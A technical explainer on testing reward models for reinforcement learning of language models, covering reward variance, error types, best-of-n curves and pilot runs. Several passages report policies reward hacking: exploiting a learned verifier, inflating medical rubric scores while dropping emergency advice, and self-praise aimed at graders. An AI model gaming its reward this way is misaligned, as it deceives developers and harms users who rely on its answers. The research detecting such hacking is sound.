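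How much a KL penalty helps depends on its strength. Suppose correct answers score 1, overrated wrong answers score 2 and all other wrong answers score 0. If β now stands for the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy is correct 83% of the time at β = 0.5, 40% at β = 0.2 and less than 1% at β = 0.1. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the reference reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

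A training run may end before a rare error has any effect. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very unlikely answers are negligible for a fixed training time, but the maximum probability the proof allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore cause trouble in a longer one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the earlier work with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

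√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may reach. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful distance takes the square of the number of comparisons, such as a million instead of a thousand.

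### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues show this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) using reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

The average is over answers y that the policy generates, and r̄(x) is their mean score. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen answers. It depends on the policy because only answers the policy is likely to generate contribute much to it.

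Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Reference reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middle answer | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Worst answer | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.20 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the reference reward initially rises 45 times as fast with model B as with model A. Both models give their highest score to the best answer, so B's error doesn't change which answer the policy eventually learns.

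Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a good answer a much higher score than everything else.

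Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would fix this example. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates answers well on some prompts but hardly at all on others, or when answers the policy never writes account for most of the range of its scores. GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt separately, but this also magnifies any noise in them, as may have happened with the 8B probe in Xie and colleagues' rubric experiment.

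To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia 2.8B with each of six reward models, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the reference. Five were ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was the reference with its scores squeezed together, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The reference reward rose considerably more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers.

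The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. Variance alone isn't sufficient either. Averaging it with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either measure alone. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most. But it was inaccurate, and the reference reward didn't rise accordingly.

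In the first couple of training passes, some ordinary reward models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference itself, which had a variance of 0.26. In longer runs, the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner than those from the reference and could reverse. Accuracy therefore still helps to prevent overoptimization, even when it doesn't predict early progress. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

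### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Even when the scores are well separated, two errors that lower accuracy equally can have opposite effects on training. Shang and colleagues classify errors by how they affect the growth of the reference reward.

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy may learn to write the bad answer |
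| A common bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | Harmful | The policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer that is not among the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Benign | Training doesn't make such answers more common |
| An answer the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | It contributes little to the updates |
| A common, mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy moves towards the best answer sooner |

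Scoring a mediocre answer as if it were bad is a mistake, but it can help training because of how policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO update a policy. In the simplest case, the strength with which an update reinforces an answer is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. A common answer with a decent reward can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a rare answer with an excellent one.

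Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the remaining answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer, about 18 times weaker. The mediocre answer therefore ends up with most of the probability. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer has an advantage of only about 0.2 and a tiny probability, and progress toward it almost stops.

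If the reward model also wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best answer then gets a push of 0.020 and the mediocre answer gets a slightly negative one, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes that raising the probability of one answer has no direct effect on the policy's internal scores for the others. Real answers share words and methods, so learning a mediocre solution may help a policy find a better one. In Shang and colleagues' own analysis, mediocre answers don't necessarily hinder the policy when they resemble the best answer, and they do more harm when the two push the policy in opposite directions.

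Shang and colleagues used the classification to design a harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a ranking error if every wrong answer scores below V̄(xᵢ), the average score of a sample of the policy's own answers to the prompt:

harm-aware accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ maxₖ r(xᵢ, yᵢₖ⁻) < max( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺), V̄(xᵢ) ) ]

If the reward model gives the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it counts as an error only if the policy's average score is 0.5 or lower. At an average of 0.8, it doesn't count, because training would make neither answer more common.

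This makes more sense for preference pairs than for pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In every forgiven case, the better answer also scores below the policy's average, so training makes the policy less likely to produce it. That may be harmless, or even useful, if the answer is merely the less bad of two. But it is harmful if the answer is correct, and the measure doesn't show that harm.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four policies, each with 13 reward models, and repeated every run three times. ArmoRM again supplied the reference reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in reference reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually led to lower regret. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2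 to 0.8, so the results for any single policy are very uncertain. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently help.

### What correctness pairs leave out

A reward can also be accurate about correctness and still encourage behaviour that developers don't want. The answer key is the clearest example. Used as a reward, it ranks every label-sensitive pair correctly because it defines which answer is right, but it gives a correct answer the same reward however the policy reached it.

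In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding correct final answers. They cut off its written reasoning at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the answer is settled before the reasoning begins, the reasoning can't have influenced it. They also removed the final answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two answers match, that suggests the reasoning is clear enough to follow on its own.

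Training improved accuracy, but the reasoning came to matter less to the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 17, GPT-4o mini became less able to reach the answer from the reasoning. In a task about manipulating matrices, the policy's accuracy could rise while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures of the reasoning improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning mattered little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model may be able to solve these tasks without writing anything down. A developer would have learned little from the reasoning about how the policy reached its answers, though the reasoning wasn't necessarily false.

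Correctness pairs don't test honesty about uncertainty either. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that doesn't know the answer earns an average reward of 0.25 by guessing and 0 by admitting it doesn't know. A wrong guess and an admission are both marked incorrect, so they never appear together in a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A reward model could therefore always prefer the confident guess without losing any accuracy.

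A rubric for open-ended questions can cover more than a final answer, but a policy can still exploit whatever the rubric leaves out or undervalues. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, where the reward was a weighted sum over the rubric criteria that each answer met. The policy's score on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the ones from before this training 66% and 94% of the time.

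The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 |

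A policy could score higher by mentioning one more medical term, even if it dropped the most important advice. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters, and the answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

A more accurate judge of the same criteria would probably not have prevented this, because the policy also met more of them when scored by a judge from a different model family. Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria only to 27.1. Grouping the criteria so that several had to be met together, without changing their wording, raised it to 34.9. Adding explicit failure conditions and rewriting each group as a single description raised it to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's score.

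The damage also depended on the subject. In writing tasks, the equivalent score rose by 16 points, and judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained policy. Language models scored every answer, so the medical results don't directly show how clinicians would rate the answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal but attributed it to rubrics that omit important mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since regrouping the medical criteria recovered only about a third of the loss. The paper also cites earlier work in which policies learned to get undeserved rewards from the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Testing for this would require pairs in which the worse answer includes praise of itself, which are rare among ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

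### What a rule-based checker fixes

Using a rule-based checker wherever an answer key exists removes some of these problems. A program that compares final answers doesn't give higher scores to text for being long or confident, and its rules don't become less reliable as the policy's style changes.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small language model trained to verify mathematics answers, which did well on a fixed test. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit this verifier, accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable. Scoring answers with GPT-4o throughout training revealed the growing gap between the trained verifier's rewards and actual correctness.

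A checker that returns only 0 or 1 also limits the damage from rare errors in best-of-n. If it wrongly accepts the overrated answers from the first example, they tie with the correct answers instead of beating them. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it picks a wrongly accepted answer about 1% of the time, however many answers it samples.

Reinforcement learning can still find such errors and make them more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes false positives, in which a verifier rewards an incorrect answer, from false negatives, in which it rejects a correct one. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favors correct answers, though less strongly. A trick that always passes is more dangerous because, on problems that a policy solves 30% of the time, switching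 to the trick more than triples its reward.

Binary rewards can also have too little variance. If a policy is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half its answers are right, about 0.01 when 1% are, and zero when all or none are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments in which rewards based only on outcomes reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving the policy with little more to learn from.

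Partial credit can give a policy something to learn from when full success is rare, but it may bring back the problem of mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some other cases, the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

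Finally, checking a final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using decisions that follow from explicit, executable rules, so a program can check whether each reason the policy gives affects the decision.

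## Testing the reward model on the policy's own answers

A fixed test set can't contain the answers a policy will write after training has changed it. A developer whose reward model does well on fixed pairs can therefore test it again on the policy's own answers, before training and at several points during a short run.

### Groups from the starting policy

The developer takes a few hundred questions like those planned for training, keeps them out of the training set, and has the starting policy answer each one several times. The number of answers per question, the prompt format and the sampling temperature should match the planned run, because an algorithm such as GRPO will compare answers within groups like these. The developer then uses an answer key or human labelers to mark every answer right or wrong. Human labelers shouldn't see the rewards, since a high reward could persuade them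 that a doubtful answer is correct.

In each group with both right and wrong answers, the developer calculates how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, then averages over those groups. The share of such mixed groups matters too. If a policy is right with probability p, independently on each attempt, a group of m answers is all right or all wrong with probability

pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ

For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90% or 10%, and 66% when p is 95% or 5%.

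The developer also counts the groups whose rewards are nearly equal, using a threshold for how close they must be. For a judge that samples its verdicts, a natural threshold is the typical difference between two scores it gives the same answer. Combining the two counts gives four cases.

| Answers in the group | Rewards clearly differ | Rewards nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | Training favors right answers if the ranking is correct | The reward model misses the difference |
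| All right or all wrong | Training favors something other than a correct final answer | Little to learn, as with an answer key |

The accuracy test leaves out groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, because they contain no pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, but training still uses them. If the reward model prefers the longest of eight correct answers, training will make long answers more common. Correlating reward with length within these groups is a quick way to find such a preference.

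### Best-of-n curves

With more answers per question, the developer can plot the average reward and the share of correct picks against n. This doesn't require a new sample for every n. Sort the N answers to a question from the lowest score to the highest. The answer at rank i is the best of n randomly drawn answers with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The next table applies this to the eight answers scored by hand earlier, three correct and five wrong. In the last two columns, the wrong answer that scored 1.6 scores 2.5 instead.

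| n | Reward, original scores | Correct, original scores | Reward, one overrated answer | Correct, one overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.74 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 54% | 1.48 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 66% | 2.11 | 44% |
| 8 | 2.10 | 100% | 2.50 | 0% |

The change lowers pairwise accuracy only from 80% to 73%, but it turns a rising curve into one that peaks at n = 2. The reward rises in both cases, so the developer can detect the problem only by using the labels. A single question is weak evidence, so the developer should plot the average over all questions. If that average falls while the reward rises, the reward model isn't ready to be used in training.

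A good curve is weaker evidence, because best-of-n stays close to the starting policy. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a KL divergence of only 3.2. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small policies with PPO, and the reference reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200. The same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but no practical n gives a divergence near 200.

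### A pilot run and when to stop it

A pilot run applies the planned training recipe for a limited number of steps. Two extra runs help interpret its results. One uses the answer key as the reward, where a key exists, and gives a rough idea of how much the policy could gain. The other uses random rewards and shows how much of the gain comes from the training procedure itself.

At several checkpoints, the policy answers held-out questions and the labelers check its answers, again without seeing the rewards. Wolf and colleagues ran a similar test every 300 steps in runs of 6,000 steps, using 2,000 unseen instructions and a larger reward model in place of labelers. With labelers, they would have needed people to check 40,000 answers per run. A smaller test with two answers to each of 200 questions at four checkpoints requires labelers to check 1,600.

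Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the two rewards. A simpler precaution is to label an extra batch of the top-scoring answers and report the results separately from those for the random sample.

The run should stop if the reward keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls by more than its margin of error. It should also stop if ranking accuracy within mixed groups drops to about 50%, or if most mixed groups receive nearly equal rewards, as happened with the saturated 8B probe in Xie and colleagues' experiment. If the reward rises while correctness stays level, it is less clear whether to stop. Reading the top-scoring answers may then reveal a trick for earning reward before it becomes common.

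Scores from an ordinary scalar reward model aren't probabilities, so the developer can't subtract the share of correct answers from them. But the developer can check whether answers with a given score are still correct as often as they were at the start. If answers scoring between 2 and 3 were right 80% of the time at the start and 55% of the time at a later checkpoint, on the same questions, the reward model has become less reliable for this policy.

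Overoptimization from stopping training too late can be hard to undo. In one of Wolf and colleagues' setups, each new round of training continued from the last policy, with a reward model retrained on fresh labels. The policy was overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average reference reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved each round. A developer should therefore save earlier checkpoints and return to one of them instead of trying to repair the final policy.

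### A worked case: 25,600 checked answers

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran many of these checks in one experiment. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built the reward model they tested. The model is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Given a mathematics problem and a solution, it estimates the probability p that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key.

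The aim was a calibrated reward, meaning that about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are correct. The researchers averaged p over both orders of the options, then adjusted it:

r = σ( a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b )

They fitted a and b to 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, which gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, and kept both values fixed. With these values, a p of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The adjustment never changes the order of two answers, so it can improve calibration but not ranking.

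They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training ran for 100 steps, each using eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. A program checked every answer against the key and logged the result, which wasn't used in training. A comparison run used the underlying 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge, with the same prompt and adjustment method. Its reward came from the probabilities it gave to the option letters.

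| Measure | FuturixAI's model | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUC over all the policy's answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Scores the only correct answer in a group highest | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Trained policy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting the rewards into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the mean reward and the share of correct answers in each range. A reward model that gave every answer the same reward, equal to the overall share of correct answers, would have no calibration error but couldn't rank the answers, so it is necessary to measure both calibration and ranking.

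FuturixAI's model gave rewards that were slightly too low throughout, but a constant gap does little harm under GRPO. A shift in the gap towards positive values would have suggested that the policy was exploiting the reward model, but no such trend appears in the logs.

The policy's answers grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056. Such growth would normally be suspicious, but here it seems to come from learning to solve the problems, not from a flaw in this reward model. Training on the answer key produced almost the same length, 1,049 tokens, while training on random rewards produced 863.

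The AUC overstates how well the model ranks answers to the same question. It also includes comparisons between correct answers to easy problems and wrong answers to hard ones, so a reward model can raise its AUC just by scoring answers to easy problems higher. In groups with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, a model that scored the correct answer higher in 95.6% of comparisons would rank it first at least 69% of the time. The actual figure was 59.3%, and the difference is partly because these groups come from problems the policy usually gets wrong.

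### Groups with nothing to rank

The starting policy scored 72.2% on MATH500, so both judges helped. FuturixAI's model was better on every on-policy measure in the table, but the policy trained with it scored only 1.3 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the true difference could be zero.

One reason is that in 57% of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. These groups have no right answer to rank above a wrong one, so better ranking can help only in the other 43%. At the start, the policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems (15%), so most of the groups in the 57% probably had eight right answers.

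Using harder problems would reduce the number of groups in which every answer is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained further policies on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. They also gave wrong answers partial credit, based on how far the solution got before its first error, to make use of groups with eight wrong answers.

One test of whether the reward model could find real errors used the starting policy to restart 800 failed solutions partway through. Restarting just before the step the model had flagged led to a correct answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when restarting just after it. With a randomly chosen step, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps therefore tended to spoil the solutions.

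On these problems, however, the reward model was overconfident. It gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct, and its AUC fell to 0.89. Of the answers used to fit a and b, 36% were correct. A fixed adjustment suits answers with a mix of right and wrong similar to the one it was fitted on. This may explain why the rewards were too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was right more often, and too high on the hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggested refitting a and b on about a hundred labeled hard answers but had not yet tried it.

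### Short pilots can mislead

The same experiment shows how much the length of a pilot matters. The table gives MATH500 scores at two checkpoints in each run.

| Reward | All problems, step 50 | All problems, step 100 | Hard problems, step 25 | Hard problems, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| FuturixAI's model | 73.9% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 74.1% |
| Comparison judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | – | – |
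| Answer key with partial credit | – | – | 71.9% | 75.7% |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | – | – |

A developer who stopped the first pilot at step 50 would have ranked the comparison judge first. On the hard problems, the policy trained with the partial-credit answer key scored slightly below the starting policy at step 25 but had the highest score at step 50. Most of these differences are too small to trust, because testing one checkpoint twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%, and the researchers trained only one policy with each reward.

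The lack of an early gain is therefore a poor reason to reject a reward model, and a clear fall in correctness while the reward rises is a better one. If a pilot shows no problems, that is evidence only for the number of training steps it ran.

### Updating the reward model during training

If fresh samples show that the reward model is getting worse, the developer can retrain it and continue, most directly by labeling the policy's new answers and adding them to the training data. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, with 1,000 newly labeled instructions per round. The gap between the reward model and the reference narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. Training on labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest.

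Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old ones. They give each labeled pair a weight based on

[π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more. For whole answers, this ratio can be enormous, and a few pairs would dominate. The researchers therefore raise it to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. On a summarization task, two rounds of reweighting raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by the reference reward.

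Much of that gain may come from a second change: after each round, the researchers also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't require a new reward model.

Other methods use the reward model's own scores as labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer good if it scores above the model's estimate of the average reward for that prompt, and bad if it scores below. It discards groups in which every answer is labeled good or every answer is labeled bad. The reward model's average accuracy on six fixed tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the improved model won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks.

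Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, retrain a small part of the reward model at every step, using the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a pair. They also give the reward model the policy's internal states as input. They report that scores within a group often become nearly identical late in training, and they add a loss term that spreads the scores out.

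Both methods improved results on outside benchmarks, but neither replaces fresh labels. If the reward model scores a wrong answer too high, the update treats that answer as a good one, and the error can grow. Spreading out the scores doesn't help identify the right answer. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the policy and the reward model together but still tests against an outside standard. For computer-use tasks, the policy attempts each task 16 times, and the researchers compare the reward model's predictions with the verifiable outcomes.

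### Cost and the case for other models' answers

Shang and colleagues note that sampling from the starting policy takes little compute compared with training it, and that the same samples can be used for every reward model under consideration. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, each step took 340 seconds, 146 of them for the reward model, so 100 steps took about nine and a half hours on two GPUs. Ackermann and colleagues found that two rounds of retraining lengthened a nine-hour run by 19%.

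Labeling is the larger expense when people have to do it. An answer key removes that expense, but the test result may not carry over to questions without a key. When FuturixAI's model gave an answer a probability above 0.9, the answer was right 94% of the time on a general knowledge test but only 74% of the time on code. A developer should have people label at least a small sample from the area where the reward model will be used.

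*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* raises a stronger objection. It found that accuracy on pairs written by the starting policy didn't consistently predict the trained policy's performance better than accuracy on pairs written by other models. But a developer who has already chosen a reward model needs to know how often it will be wrong in a particular run, and whether that rate changes during the run, which answers from other models can't show.

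There is also some evidence that the source of the answers matters when training a judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained judges on answers from a Llama 3 model, from Qwen3-8B or from the policy itself, Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge improved on held-out answers from its own source, but the judges trained on the other models' answers did not improve performance on the downstream task. Held-out accuracy alone therefore did not show which judges would help downstream.

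### Matching claims to evidence

Even a successful pilot doesn't test behavior that its labels don't cover. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support, assuming a good result and a stated margin of error.

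| Evidence | Strongest sentence a report may write |
|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | "The reward model scores the correct answer higher in 92% of pairs like these." |
| Fixed pairs with controls | "Its ranking of these pairs does not depend mainly on length, format or the other features we varied." |
| Labeled groups from the starting policy | "It ranks this policy's answers to these kinds of question well before training begins." |
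| Best-of-n curve | "Choosing this policy's highest-scoring answer increases correctness for n up to 64." |
| Pilot run with fresh labels | "With these settings, training for 100 steps increased correctness, and we found no sign of overoptimization." |
| Behavioral tests of the final policy | "The trained policy behaved well on the kinds of prompt we tested, including attempts to make it fail." |
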